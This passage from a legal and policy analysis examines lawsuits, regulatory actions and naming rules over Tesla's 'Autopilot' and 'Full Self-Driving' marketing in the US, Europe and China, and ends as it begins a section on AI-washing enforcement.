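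Tesla responded that of the more than 11 million people who visited its site in December 2019, only about 14,000, or roughly one in 800, visited the Autopilot page. Lin answered that most visitors were probably not there to buy Full Self-Driving, so the figures revealed little about the people who did. The figures also left out anyone using an ad blocker, visits to the Model S and Model X pages (which sometimes carried the same statement) and most of 2017. These are good reasons to discount Tesla's figures, but neither side had the number of Full Self-Driving buyers who opened the Autopilot page, and LoSavio had the burden of proof.

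Lin granted only part of what he asked for. She excluded the cross-country prediction because Musk had made it only four times, one of his posts had drawn about 300 reactions, and there was no evidence that it had ever appeared on Tesla's website. She also excluded people who had bought only Enhanced Autopilot, since that package did not promise full self-driving.

She found that class members could prove the other parts of their case together. The plaintiffs' marketing expert explained why the hardware statement would matter to a reasonable buyer, although he had not yet done a survey. Their technical expert testified that the sensors in every version of the hardware struggled in bad weather, and Tesla offered no expert to rebut him. For damages, the plaintiffs proposed that Tesla refund what each buyer had paid for Full Self-Driving, on the theory that it had delivered nothing of value.

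On 18 August 2025 Lin certified three classes in California. The first covered people who paid for the package before Tesla introduced an arbitration agreement in May 2017, and the second covered later customers who had opted out of it. The third covered members of the first two who might buy the software again and wanted an order stopping Tesla from repeating the statement.

### The Ninth Circuit's reversal

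Tesla appealed, arguing that nothing proved every class member had seen the statement (Chiem, *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify Self-Driving False Ad Class*, 2026). LoSavio's lawyers replied that the evidence supported "an inference of class exposure" (Mealey's, *Tesla Driver Defends Class Certification Based On Unfair 'Self-Driving' Claims*, 2026).

On 16 October 2026, three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, sided with Tesla. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that they found too many individual questions about what buyers had viewed before paying. According to Ehsan's *Tesla Just Won in Court* (2026), the decisive fact was that customers could complete a purchase without visiting the Autopilot page, which Lin had acknowledged. Lin thought the inference held despite this fact,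 but the appeals court disagreed.

The judges reversed certification of all three classes, including the one that sought only a change in Tesla's conduct. They made no finding about the hardware, and the case continues before Lin. Their decision is unpublished, so it does not bind courts in other cases.

The legal question is more whether every buyer had to encounter the statement than how many people read it. Shoppers can't buy a carton of eggs without having the label in front of them, so courts assume they were exposed to it even if many never read it. Tesla's customers may have read the Autopilot page much more carefully than anyone reads an egg carton, but they could buy the software without opening the page.

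Suing over a label doesn't guarantee class certification. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit reversed certification in *Rusoff v. Happy Group*, a case about the words "pasture raised" on egg cartons. Kilpatrick's *Ninth Circuit reverses class certification in deceptive advertising litigation* explains that the plaintiffs had lost their expert on industry standards and had no other way to prove deception for the whole class. LoSavio might have had a similar problem if he had built his case on the name "Full Self-Driving". He could easily have shown that class members saw the name, but he would also have needed common evidence of what it led them to believe, and Tesla could have pointed to its disclaimers.

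The buyers have asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case and clarify the standard for class actions over deceptive advertising, as Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports. That request appears to be pending. If it fails, they could propose a smaller class of people who can show they saw the hardware statement, though few customers are likely to have kept evidence of the web pages they read in 2017. They could also sue individually, but as Ehsan points out, the legal costs would usually exceed the price of the software.

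### What a regulator and a class must prove

One of the provisions that the DMV accused Tesla of breaking is in California's Consumer Legal Remedies Act, which LoSavio also invoked. The table compares what each side has to establish.

| Issue | DMV | Class seeking damages |
|---|---|---|
| The statement | Tesla made it in its advertising | Tesla made it to the whole class |
| Deception | It was untrue or likely to mislead | The same, with evidence that works for the whole class |
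| Who saw it | No proof needed about particular buyers | Proof, or a sound inference, that it reached the class |
| Reliance | Not required | A court can infer it if the statement was important and reached the class |
| Financial loss | Relevant only to restitution | Required, with a method for calculating it across the class |
| Possible result | Licence suspension or revocation, and restitution where available | Refunds or other damages |

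The comparison isn't perfect, because the DMV never brought a charge over the hardware statement and the buyers' surviving claims did not rest on the product names. A final victory for the DMV would therefore not prove LoSavio's case. A loss in one kind of lawsuit also doesn't settle the others. Investors who sued over Tesla's safety claims lost on appeal in December 2025 for a different reason. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla, Elon Musk End Investor Autopilot Accusations on Appeal* (2025) reports that they lost because they had misread what Musk said.

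The exposure requirement makes sense because a person who never saw a statement wasn't deceived by it. But it also gives sellers a reason to put their boldest claims on pages that customers can skip, since class actions over those claims are harder to bring. A regulator can still act against the claims, although that may not help people who have already paid. The DMV asked for restitution in 2022, but the penalty it announced in 2025 included none.

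## How a product name enters a crash trial

The Tesla buyers in California lost their class action because they could not show that all of them had seen the company's statement about hardware. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami returned a $243 million verdict in August 2025 for a man injured while standing beside a parked car and the family of a woman killed there. Their misrepresentation claim failed because they had not relied on anything Tesla said, but the name "Autopilot" still served as evidence that the danger of trusting the car was not obvious.

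### The crash and the driver

In early 2019, George McGee bought a 2019 Model S, partly to help with the 100-mile drive between Boca Raton and Key Largo. On 25 April, he was driving with Autopilot on along Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road, a few miles from home. Autopilot's limit on such roads was 45 mph, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and the car was going 62. About a minute before the crash, the display had shown a message that the cruise control would not brake while he pressed the accelerator.

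McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. She died and he was seriously injured.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts about the car that both sides accepted. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it sounded no alarm and never applied the emergency brakes. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before the impact. McGee told the emergency operator that he had been looking down, and later accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away.

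In the three months the driver had owned the car, the system had given him 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and continuing with Autopilot on. On the day of the crash, he had already received one strikeout and five audible warnings.

### How the name reached the jury

The plaintiffs brought four claims, and Judge Beth Bloom dismissed two in June 2025. The manufacturing claim failed because nothing suggested that McGee's car differed from Tesla's design. The negligent misrepresentation claim failed because Florida law requires the injured person to have relied on the false statement. The plaintiffs argued that McGee's reliance should be enough because his driving hurt them, but Bloom disagreed.

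The two remaining claims, design defect and failure to warn, went to trial. Both were strict liability claims, so the plaintiffs had to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that Tesla had been careless.

The name mattered most to the failure-to-warn claim. A manufacturer has no duty to warn of an obvious danger, and Tesla argued that every licensed driver knows it is dangerous not to watch the road. Bloom instead asked whether it was obviously dangerous to rely on Autopilot to avoid a collision. She found that reasonable people could disagree, partly because the word "Autopilot" arguably implied a more capable car than the one Tesla sold. She also cited Elon Musk's claims about the system and a safety report on Tesla's website.

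The test is what a reasonable person would find obvious, so Bloom held that it did not matter whether McGee had seen or relied on any of this. In that respect, her test resembles the one the California DMV applied to Tesla's advertising. A label can therefore help the case of an injured stranger who could not have sued over the label itself.

Tesla also argued that it owed no warning to a driver who already knew the danger. McGee admitted that the car was not self-driving, that it would not stop at stop signs and that he was responsible for it. But he also testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes, and that he expected it to stop for a parked car. Bloom thought a juror could believe both parts of his testimony. Participants in the AAA experiment had held much the same two beliefs.

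Tesla's warnings did not end the case either, for reasons that had little to do with the name. Bloom treated the messages on the display as instructions rather than warnings because they told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel without mentioning injury or death. The owner's manual did mention both, and it told drivers not to use the steering feature on city streets. McGee had never read the manual, which would normally defeat a claim about its contents. But Bloom let the claim proceed because the manual was on the car's touchscreen, and a jury could find that Tesla had made it too hard to reach.

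### The links between the name and the crash

To blame the crash on Tesla's marketing, the plaintiffs had to show that the name and Musk's statements exaggerated what the car could do, that McGee believed the exaggeration, and that he looked away from the road because of it. They also had to show that looking away led to the crash, but nobody seriously disputed this, since both sides agreed that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

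Reasonable evidence supports the claim that the name exaggerates. The federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), concluded that "Autopilot" suggests the driver is not in control, and Teoh's survey also supports the claim. The plaintiffs' evidence was weaker. Their expert Mary Cummings conceded that she had no study or data showing that the term confused users. They also cited a survey that Tesla had commissioned in Germany, in which 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, thought the car could drive itself.

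The weakest link is between the marketing and McGee's own beliefs. There was no evidence that he had heard or read Musk's statements, or had seen the video in which the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". He did not think Musk had influenced his decision to buy the car. He said his beliefs came from information on the vehicle and, probably, from online videos, one of which showed people driving without their hands. He knew the product's name, but it's hard to say whether he would have expected less of the same car with a plainer name. Driving it for three months had presumably shaped his expectations too, as a single drive did for participants in the AAA experiment.

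The claim that McGee's belief about the car made him inattentive was also open to challenge. Cummings thought McGee had assumed that the car would "pick up his slack", but McGee never said so. She accepted that it would be speculative to claim he would have left the phone alone in a car without Autopilot. People reach for phones in ordinary cars, and other drivers had run the same stop sign without any such system. The plaintiffs' best evidence on this point was McGee's testimony that he expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle, because a driver who believes that has less reason to look up.

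### Monitoring, road limits and missing data

Much of the plaintiffs' case would have been the same if Tesla had called Autopilot "Drive Assist". *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla on appeal, lists three technologies that the plaintiffs said the car should have had. One would have stopped drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, another would have monitored them with a camera, and the third would have braked automatically for hazards outside the lane.

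Driver monitoring is much more closely connected to McGee than the name is. Tesla's system recorded his misuse 23 times, and he could get Autopilot back by stopping and changing gear. Cummings thought the changes in Tesla's December 2023 recall would probably have prevented the crash, because they would probably have suspended McGee from Autopilot that day. But the lockouts also help Tesla, because a driver who has been locked out so often has had plenty of notice that he is supposed to pay attention.

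The evidence on road limits mostly concerned what Tesla knew. After a fatal crash in 2016, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, recommended that six carmakers, including Tesla, confine systems like Autopilot to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla did not respond. Autopilot still worked on Card Sound Road in 2019, although the manual said its steering feature was only for highways and other limited-access roads. But a limit would not necessarily have saved Benavides. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that it would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, and he could have dropped his phone with Autopilot off.

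The Chamber of Commerce replies that the three technologies were not industry custom in 2019. That may be true, but General Motors' Super Cruise already had road limits and camera monitoring, so both were feasible.

The plaintiffs also accused Tesla of withholding or deleting data from the crash. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, Bloom sanctioned the company in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, after an independent researcher recovered data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist. The sanctions came after the verdict, but the jury had already heard evidence about the data. That evidence could have made jurors angrier with Tesla, even though it had no bearing on how drivers understand "Autopilot".

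Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* infers that the jury accepted the theories about road limits and monitoring, and suggests that the data and Tesla's habit of overstating Autopilot may have influenced the punishment. That is plausible, but the jury assigned Tesla a single percentage of responsibility without dividing it among the pieces of evidence, so nobody can say how much of the verdict came from the name.

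### The dispute over Musk's statements

Musk's statements helped to show that the danger was not obvious, and they bore on whether Tesla deserved punishment. In 2016, for example, he had said that the car's radar would detect anything dense in its path and that the car should not hit it, even if the object were "an alien spaceship". A jury could easily find this relevant because the car in this case drove into a parked Tahoe.

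Tesla's objection is also understandable, because jurors might assume that McGee had acted on Musk's promises, although nobody had shown that he knew of them. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that Bloom should not have admitted the statements and that the error justified a new trial. The company had some reason to complain about how the plaintiffs' lawyers had used them. Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* reports that the court had criticised the lawyers for taking statements out of context, calling this "misleading" and "manipulative".

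Bloom's order says that two days before the crash, Musk claimed Autopilot was so advanced that it did not require driver monitoring. But in the words it quotes, Musk said he thought the system would need to detect hands on the wheel for "at least six months". He was making a wildly optimistic prediction, not telling owners that they could stop paying attention that week.

Bloom rejected Tesla's motion in February 2026. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that she found that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments.

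### The damages

The jury valued the harm at $129 million, made up of $59 million for Benavides's parents and $70 million for Angulo. It found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, which made Tesla's share $42.57 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, so he was not a defendant at the trial, and Tesla did not have to pay his share.

The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing the total to $242.57 million. Tesla had rejected the plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million before the trial, according to Fortune (2025).

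Punitive damages are meant to punish and deter. Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, and in car cases courts look for a disregard for life comparable to that in manslaughter. Bloom had let the jury consider punitive damages because the NTSB had warned Tesla, because there was evidence that the company could have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads, and because it had arguably misrepresented the risks in public statements. The judge also told jurors to consider Tesla's resources. The award was about 0.02% of the company's market value, then roughly $1 trillion.

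Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times each claimant's compensatory damages. The parties disagree about whether to multiply the whole $129 million or only the part that Tesla owes. The table shows both readings and two lower figures that Tesla's supporters have proposed.

| Reading | Maximum punitive damages | Tesla's total bill |
|---|---|---|
| Three times all compensatory damages ($129 million) | $387 million, so the $200 million award stands | $242.57 million |
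| Three times Tesla's share ($42.57 million) | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
| Equal to Tesla's share, as a constitutional limit | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
| No punitive damages | None | $42.57 million |

Bloom used the first reading. The Chamber of Commerce argues for the second, pointing out that under the first, a company only 1% responsible for $1 million in harm would owe $10,000 in compensation but could face $3 million in punitive damages. The Chamber also relies on *Coates v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco*, a 2023 case in which a jury had awarded $300,000 in compensatory damages and found the defendant half responsible. Florida's Supreme Court compared the punitive award with the defendant's share, $150,000. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, says in its brief that *Coates* "effectively forecloses" the plaintiffs' reading. By writing "effectively",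 the foundation slightly concedes that the case did not settle this exact question. The second reading still looks stronger, because punitive damages are supposed to reflect the defendant's own conduct.

The cap has an exception for companies that knowingly act dangerously for unreasonable financial gain, but the Washington Legal Foundation says the plaintiffs waived it at a hearing. Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historic $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* reports Tesla's claim that the two sides agreed before the trial to a limit of three times compensatory damages. Such an agreement would settle the argument only if it also specified which compensatory damages figure to triple.

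### Why Tesla lost this trial

Two earlier lawsuits over Tesla's driving software went to trial in California state courts in 2023, and Tesla won both. One concerned an injured driver, and the other a driver who died and his two passengers. Insurance Journal overlooks these trials when it states that earlier lawsuits over the software ended without one.

Benavides and Angulo were bystanders. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* calls theirs the first such case with a victim from outside the car. The jury could put most of the blame on McGee and still compensate people who had done nothing wrong. In most states, a driver found 67% responsible for his own injuries would have recovered nothing. California has no such rule, so that rule cannot explain the two verdicts in Tesla's favour there. With so few trials, it's difficult to tell whether the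 victims' innocence, the evidence about what Tesla knew or something else made the difference.

Unlike bystanders, drivers and their families can claim that the driver relied on what Tesla said. Genesis Mendoza Martinez died in February 2023 when his Model S, with Autopilot on, hit a fire engine that was blocking part of a California motorway. According to 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), a Chinese news report, Judge Vince Chhabria let the Mendoza family's claim of fraudulent misrepresentation proceed in May 2025. Chhabria found the name "Autopilot" misleading and held that Musk's statements could support the claim. Tesla later settled on confidential terms, so no jury decided whether Mendoza had believed Musk's statements.

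The two cases show that a driver can sue over the label directly but has to answer for his own inattention, while a bystander avoids that problem but must find another way to bring the label into the case.

### The appeal and the Florida bill

Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The attorneys general of those three states filed a brief supporting the company on 9 July 2026. Electrek reports that they want the court to enter judgment for Tesla or order a new trial. If the court upholds Tesla's liability, they want it to remove the punitive damages or at least reduce them to $127.71 million, three times the net compensatory damages.

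The punitive award looks more vulnerable than the finding of liability. In *Tesla v. Banner*, another fatal Autopilot case, a Florida appeals court ruled in February 2025 that the plaintiff could not seek punitive damages. The court found that Autopilot was "state-of-the-art" and met industry standards, and that Tesla had repeatedly warned against misuse. Judge Bloom distinguished *Banner* because it arose at an earlier stage, with less evidence of what Tesla knew. The Washington Legal Foundation counters that the *Banner* plaintiff had already finished gathering evidence.

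Marketing may matter to this disagreement. The court in *Banner* reasoned that Tesla could not be held responsible for leaving out technology that nobody had built and Tesla had never promised. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* can cite Musk's claims about braking and technology that other carmakers already had.

In criticizing the verdict, the Washington Legal Foundation also argues that if a company is liable because a safety feature makes drivers careless, the same reasoning could apply to seat belts and airbags. This objection has some force against a theory based on complacency alone, but less where the maker encouraged the complacency. Seat belts, unlike Tesla's feature, are not sold under a name that suggests the car will do the driving.

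The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending in its latest update, dated 9 July 2026. The Eleventh Circuit does not appear to have ruled since.

Florida's legislature could also change the rules for future crashes. Republican senator Tom Leek introduced Senate Bill 1616, which would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages against them only in narrow circumstances. The bill died in the Judiciary Committee on 13 March 2026, but Leek can introduce it again in the next session.

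## How driving law classifies automation and restricts names

The courts and the California DMV judged Tesla's product names after buyers had paid or someone had died. Driving law can apply earlier because it classifies vehicles before they carry the public, and some newer laws restrict the words a company may use according to the vehicle's class. Without that link, a company can gain by claiming less automation to the agency than it advertises to customers.

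### What a modest description saves

Section 38750 of California's Vehicle Code defines autonomous technology as technology capable of driving a vehicle "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator". The definition excludes systems that only assist a driver, so it covers SAE Level 3 and above.

A company whose cars are classified as autonomous needs a DMV permit even to test them on public roads. In 2016 a permit holder had to carry $5 million in insurance or an equivalent bond, train its test drivers and report collisions within ten days. It also had to publish a yearly count of "disengagements", times when the software stopped driving or the driver took over for safety. Offering the cars to the public required a second permit. A company selling driver assistance needed neither permit, although the federal regulator NHTSA has required crash reports for Level 2 systems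 too since 2021.

The manufacturer usually decides which side of the line it is on, since it assigns the SAE level itself.

### Uber's cars in San Francisco

On 14 December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers around San Francisco in Volvos that it promoted as self-driving. An employee sat behind the wheel of each car, and Uber had no permit. Anthony Levandowski, who ran the programme, argued that Uber did not need one because the cars could not yet drive without somebody monitoring them and so were not autonomous under the statute. He compared them to Teslas running Autopilot, whose owners needed no permit.

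The DMV ordered Uber to stop the same day. Twenty other companies had already obtained permits for much the same testing. Uber had a textual argument, since a prototype that needs frequent human intervention arguably lacks the "capability" to drive unmonitored. But Uber's reading would have left the test permit with almost nothing to cover. The rules at the time required a driver in every test car, so having one could not have exempted a car from them.

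A week later the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 Uber cars, saying Uber had not marked them as test vehicles. Uber moved the cars to Arizona, then obtained a California permit in March 2017. No court ruled on Levandowski's reading.

### What Tesla told the DMV

Tesla made a similar argument with more success. In October 2020 it gave selected customers an early version of software that could steer through city streets, and the DMV asked whether the cars were now autonomous. In letters that November and December, Tesla's lawyer Eric Williams replied that neither Autopilot nor Full Self-Driving Capability was an autonomous system, that the city-driving feature was Level 2, and that he expected the final release to be Level 2 as well. He listed road debris, emergency vehicles and construction zones among the things the software could not reliably handle.

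In January 2021, Elon Musk told Tesla investors he was highly confident the car would drive itself more reliably than a human by the end of the year. According to a DMV memo of a call that March, a Tesla engineer said Musk's public prediction did not match "engineering reality".

Both accounts could be honest, since Williams described a particular feature and Musk predicted what would follow. Buyers would still find them hard to reconcile because they were paying for what Musk predicted.

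The DMV at first accepted the Level 2 classification. In January 2022 it told a state senator that it was reconsidering, citing software updates, videos of dangerous use and federal investigations. That July it instead brought its advertising case, which challenged what Tesla called the software but left the software outside the permit system.

Treating Uber and Tesla so differently is hard to defend on safety grounds alone. Uber's supervisors were employees it had trained for the job, while Tesla's were customers, so the classification put the less prepared group under the lighter rules. The best defence is that Uber was plainly building a car to work without a driver, whereas Tesla told the state that this feature would always need one.

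### "Robotaxi"

In July 2025 Tesla opened a ride service in the San Francisco Bay Area through an app called Robotaxi. A Tesla driver sat at the wheel and supervised Full Self-Driving. Tesla ran the service under a charter permit from the California Public Utilities Commission, which covers ordinary chauffeured cars. The commission said at the time that the permit did not allow Tesla to carry the public in an autonomous vehicle, even with a safety driver. Tesla also had a DMV permit to test autonomous cars with a driver present, but not the permits for driverless testing or public deployment.

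A passenger who ordered a robotaxi through Tesla's app was, in law, riding with a chauffeur who used driver assistance. Tesla's legal position depended on the car not being the robotaxi that the app's name suggested. The name is less dangerous than one that leads drivers to look away, because passengers can see the driver. It may still mislead investors, or people deciding whether to buy the same software for their own cars.

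### Four rules about words

In 2016, draft California DMV regulations would have stopped companies from advertising a car as "self-driving", "automated" or "auto-pilot" unless it met the legal definition of autonomous. The final version, which took effect in 2018, replaced the list of words with a general test of what a reasonable person would believe. The table compares four later rules.

| Rule | What it catches | Who enforces it | Use so far |
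|---|---|---|---|
| California Vehicle Code section 24011.5 (2023) | Names or marketing that would lead a reasonable person to think a Level 2 feature makes the car autonomous, or does something it does not do | DMV | No known penalty rests on it alone |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Listed terms used for unauthorised vehicles, and other marketing likely to confuse users about whether such a vehicle can drive itself | Mainly local trading standards officers | No known prosecution |
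| UN Regulation No 171 (2024) | Manufacturers' information that misleads customers about a driver-assistance system's abilities | National vehicle approval authorities | Did not prevent Dutch approval of "FSD Supervised" |
| China's restrictions (2025) | "Autonomous driving", "smart driving" and similar terms for driver assistance | Industry ministry and market regulator | Carmakers changed their advertising |

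The California section began as Senate Bill 1398. Once a carmaker classifies a feature as Level 2, the section bars it from naming or describing the feature as if the car were autonomous. The section also requires a separate notice to the buyer explaining what the feature can and cannot do, and treats a misleading name as misleading advertising under the older law that the DMV enforced. The DMV's first charges against Tesla predated the section by five months. The section covers how a manufacturer or dealer names or markets a "feature", so Tesla could argue that it doesn't apply to "Robotaxi", the name of a ride service.

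Britain's Act has two offences. The first is using words, symbols or marks that ministers have reserved for vehicles the government has authorised as self-driving to market any other vehicle. The Department for Transport consulted on a list in 2025, and the candidates included "self-driving" and "driverless". A prosecutor would not have to show that a listed word had misled anyone. The second offence covers confusing marketing that avoids the listed words. The government has planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027, and nobody can be prosecuted for either offence until it takes effect.

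Many countries, including those in the EU, use the UN regulation on driver control assistance systems when approving new cars. It requires manufacturers to provide truthful information to get approval. But it doesn't list forbidden names, so each authority has to decide for itself whether a name is misleading.

In April 2025, China's industry ministry called in about 60 car industry representatives after a Xiaomi car crashed in March, killing three students who had been using its driver assistance shortly beforehand. In its published summary, the ministry forbade exaggerated and false publicity in general terms, while accounts of the meeting described specific words the companies were to drop. Companies soon replaced "smart driving" with "assisted driving" in advertisements. Tesla had already removed "FSD" from its Chinese product name in March, leaving a phrase that means "intelligent assisted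 driving". The ministry decides which models may go on sale, which probably explains why it got results without a well-known prosecution.

### How "Full Self-Driving" became "Tesla Assisted Driving"

A negotiation over market access led Tesla to rename its system in Europe. In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, gave the system provisional approval under the name FSD Supervised, after testing it for more than a year and a half. RDW then had to contradict that name by explaining that a vehicle with FSD Supervised "is not self-driving".

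Other EU countries could individually recognise the Dutch decision. Seven had done so by early October, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Drops 'Full Self-Driving' Name For 'Assisted Driving' In Europe*. Officials in Sweden, Finland, Denmark and Norway had reportedly questioned whether the name could mislead drivers even with "Supervised" added. Denmark still approved the system before the name changed.

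Germany had not recognised the Dutch approval, and Tesla needed Germany's support. EU-wide approval takes the votes of 15 of the 27 member states, as Carscoops notes, and those states must also represent 65% of the EU's population. Germany has more people than any other member.

On 9 September 2026 Musk spoke to the German transport minister, Steffen Bilger, and a senior official, Stefan Schnorr. Musk's part in the talks became public in late October, when *Bundesregierung für Tesla-Fahrassistent* (Krüger, 2026) reported the ministry's answer to a question from Vinzenz Glaser, a Left party member of parliament. *Teslas Fahrassistent* (Hesse, 2026) reports that Glaser accused Bilger of accommodating Musk and making policy for the super-rich.

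The ministry had announced the results on 6 October, in BMV's *Aktueller Stand bei der Genehmigung eines Tesla-Assistenzsystems*, without making the renaming a legal order. Hesse lists three points of agreement:

- The system may exceed the speed limit by up to 10%.
- The driver remains fully responsible for driving the car.
- Tesla offered to replace "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" with "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe.

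Accounts differ on how voluntary the name change was. Herger (2026), in *Deutschland einigt sich mit Tesla und will FSD zeitnah genehmigen*, says the ministry demanded a new name so that owners would not think they had a Level 4 car, and that Tesla proposed the replacement. TechRadar's *Tesla forced to rename 'misleading' Full Self-Driving technology* treats the change as compelled, although it quotes Bilger as calling the old name only "somewhat misleading". The distinction probably mattered little to Tesla, which wanted Germany's vote.

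In return, Bilger said he would press for rapid approval across the EU. If that failed, Germany would look at what it could do alone (Stan 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software*). Germany would also argue in Brussels for the 10% allowance. This was a substantial gain for Tesla because speeding had become one of the main obstacles to approval. Sweden and France were among the countries concerned, and German authorities had themselves been critical of it. The ministry argued that slightly exceeding the limit can sometimes help traffic flow (Nedelea, *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany*).

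Tesla gave up much less. Its own notices already said that the driver was responsible, so it gave up nothing on the second point. It lost some brand recognition with the new name, but in a market where few people could use the product yet. The 10% cap restricted Tesla more, at least compared with the American version, which has a "Mad Max" mode that can drive far above the speed limit. But the version approved in the Netherlands already left that mode out. This doesn't prove that Germany accepted speeding in exchange for a new name, since the ministry may have been persuaded on each point separately.

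Nedelea points out that the German ministry backed European approval without approving the system itself. The EU vote, first due in October, slipped to December at the earliest. *Q&A* (2026), published on 1 December by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, gives 15 December as a possible date.

The new name appeared on Tesla's European websites late on 8 October, two days after the ministry's announcement. Carscoops reports that Tesla also changed its online owner's manuals, and TechRadar says the change extends to Britain. Schock (2026), in *Tesla nennt FSD in Europa jetzt „Assisted Driving“*, found no confirmed change to the software. Tesla's American site kept using "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026).

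Tesla still uses the name "Autopilot" in Europe. A page on its Irish site, titled "Autopilot and Tesla Assisted Driving Basic", says that Autopilot comes standard on every new Tesla. European pressure led Tesla to drop "Full Self-Driving" but apparently not "Autopilot", roughly the reverse of what happened in California.

According to Nedelea, the ministry's statement also included praise for the system's city driving and a claim that drivers rarely need to intervene. That may be accurate, but it may have offset some of the benefit, because similar emphasis was associated with overconfidence among participants in the AAA experiment.

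### Does reserving words work better than suing?

Tesla changed its European websites 29 days after Musk's conversation with Bilger. The DMV's advertising case took three and a half years from the first charges to Tesla's compliance. Germany had something Tesla wanted and did not enforce a rule about words, so the comparison does not show that rules made in advance work better than litigation.

California's naming ban, section 24011.5, took effect in January 2023, but Tesla went on selling "Full Self-Driving Capability" for more than a year. Tesla did not need the DMV's approval to sell a Level 2 system, so enforcement depended on the department's willingness to bring another slow case. In China, where the ministry controlled access to the market, companies changed their advertisements within weeks.

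When the law reserves a word, nobody has to prove what ordinary buyers think it means, which is an advantage over a later lawsuit. If "self-driving" is on Britain's list, a prosecutor needs to show only the advertisement and the vehicle's legal status, and Tesla's surveys and disclaimers would matter much less. A naming rule also helps buyers before they pay, whereas even a successful lawsuit helps them only years later. But the rule doesn't refund buyers, and a company could obey it while making false claims about hardware like the one in the *LoSavio* case, so a country that adopts such a rule still needs its consumer law.

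A regulator that uses approval as leverage over a name may concede something more important to safety in return, and it can do so in private. Germans learned who had taken part in the conversation only because a member of parliament asked. If a published list of reserved words had already settled the name, the ministry could have negotiated about speed on its merits.

ETSC's *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), a letter to the Dutch authority, says the system's functions appear to go beyond even the planned amendments to Regulation 171. If a car can initiate lane changes or turns while the driver's hands are off the wheel, the term "assisted driving" may be legally accurate but fail to convey how little the driver will be doing.

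### Free speech and substitute words

In the United States, a ban on words must satisfy the First Amendment, and Tesla objected to the DMV's charges on that ground in 2023. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Central Hudson* (1980), a state may prohibit misleading commercial speech outright. If the speech is not misleading, the state must show that the restriction directly serves a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. The court added in *In re R.M.J.* (1982) that a state may not completely ban information that is only potentially misleading if the seller could present it without deceiving.

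This makes Judge Cox's distinction between Tesla's two names more important. If "Full Self-Driving" is false when applied to a Level 2 car, it has no constitutional protection. "Autopilot" has an accurate meaning in aviation, so Tesla can argue that the state should have required a better explanation instead of a new name. The state would answer that explanations often fail, as "(Supervised)" largely did in the British survey.

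Section 24011.5 looks fairly safe under these cases because it prohibits only what would mislead a reasonable person. An American version of the British list would be more open to challenge, since it could punish a seller whose advertisement used a listed word but deceived nobody. In 2021, for example, a federal court in California held that the state could not stop Miyoko's Kitchen from calling a vegan spread "butter", because the state had not shown that shoppers were misled. A carmaker would have a harder case, given the surveys about "Autopilot" and the greater danger of a mistake. Even so, a legislature would be wise to collect such evidence for each word before reserving it.

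The other common objection is that companies will find new words that suggest the same thing. They certainly will, so a rule that only listed names would always be out of date. The Chinese ministry objected to "smart driving" even though the term doesn't directly claim autonomy, and "Robotaxi" strongly suggests autonomy without containing "self-driving" or "autonomous".

Britain's second offence and California's reasonable-person test are meant to cover such substitutes, but they also reopen the argument over what people understand. Forcing a company to change a name may still help, because until the new name has a reputation, more people may admit that they don't know what it means, as they did with BlueCruise in the British survey. This effect will be weaker for "Tesla Assisted Driving" among people who already know the system as Full Self-Driving.

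## AI marketing claims and the agencies that police them

A regulator can compare a car's name with its SAE level, but most AI products have no official levels and need no approval before they go on sale. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects customers, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects investors, police many exaggerated claims about AI products under laws much older than the products. Both have brought cases over *AI washing*, which means overstating how much AI a product uses or what its AI can do. Without a settled definition of "AI" or "agent", the agencies work out what a seller's words would lead people to believe and check whether it is true.

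### Evidence before advertising

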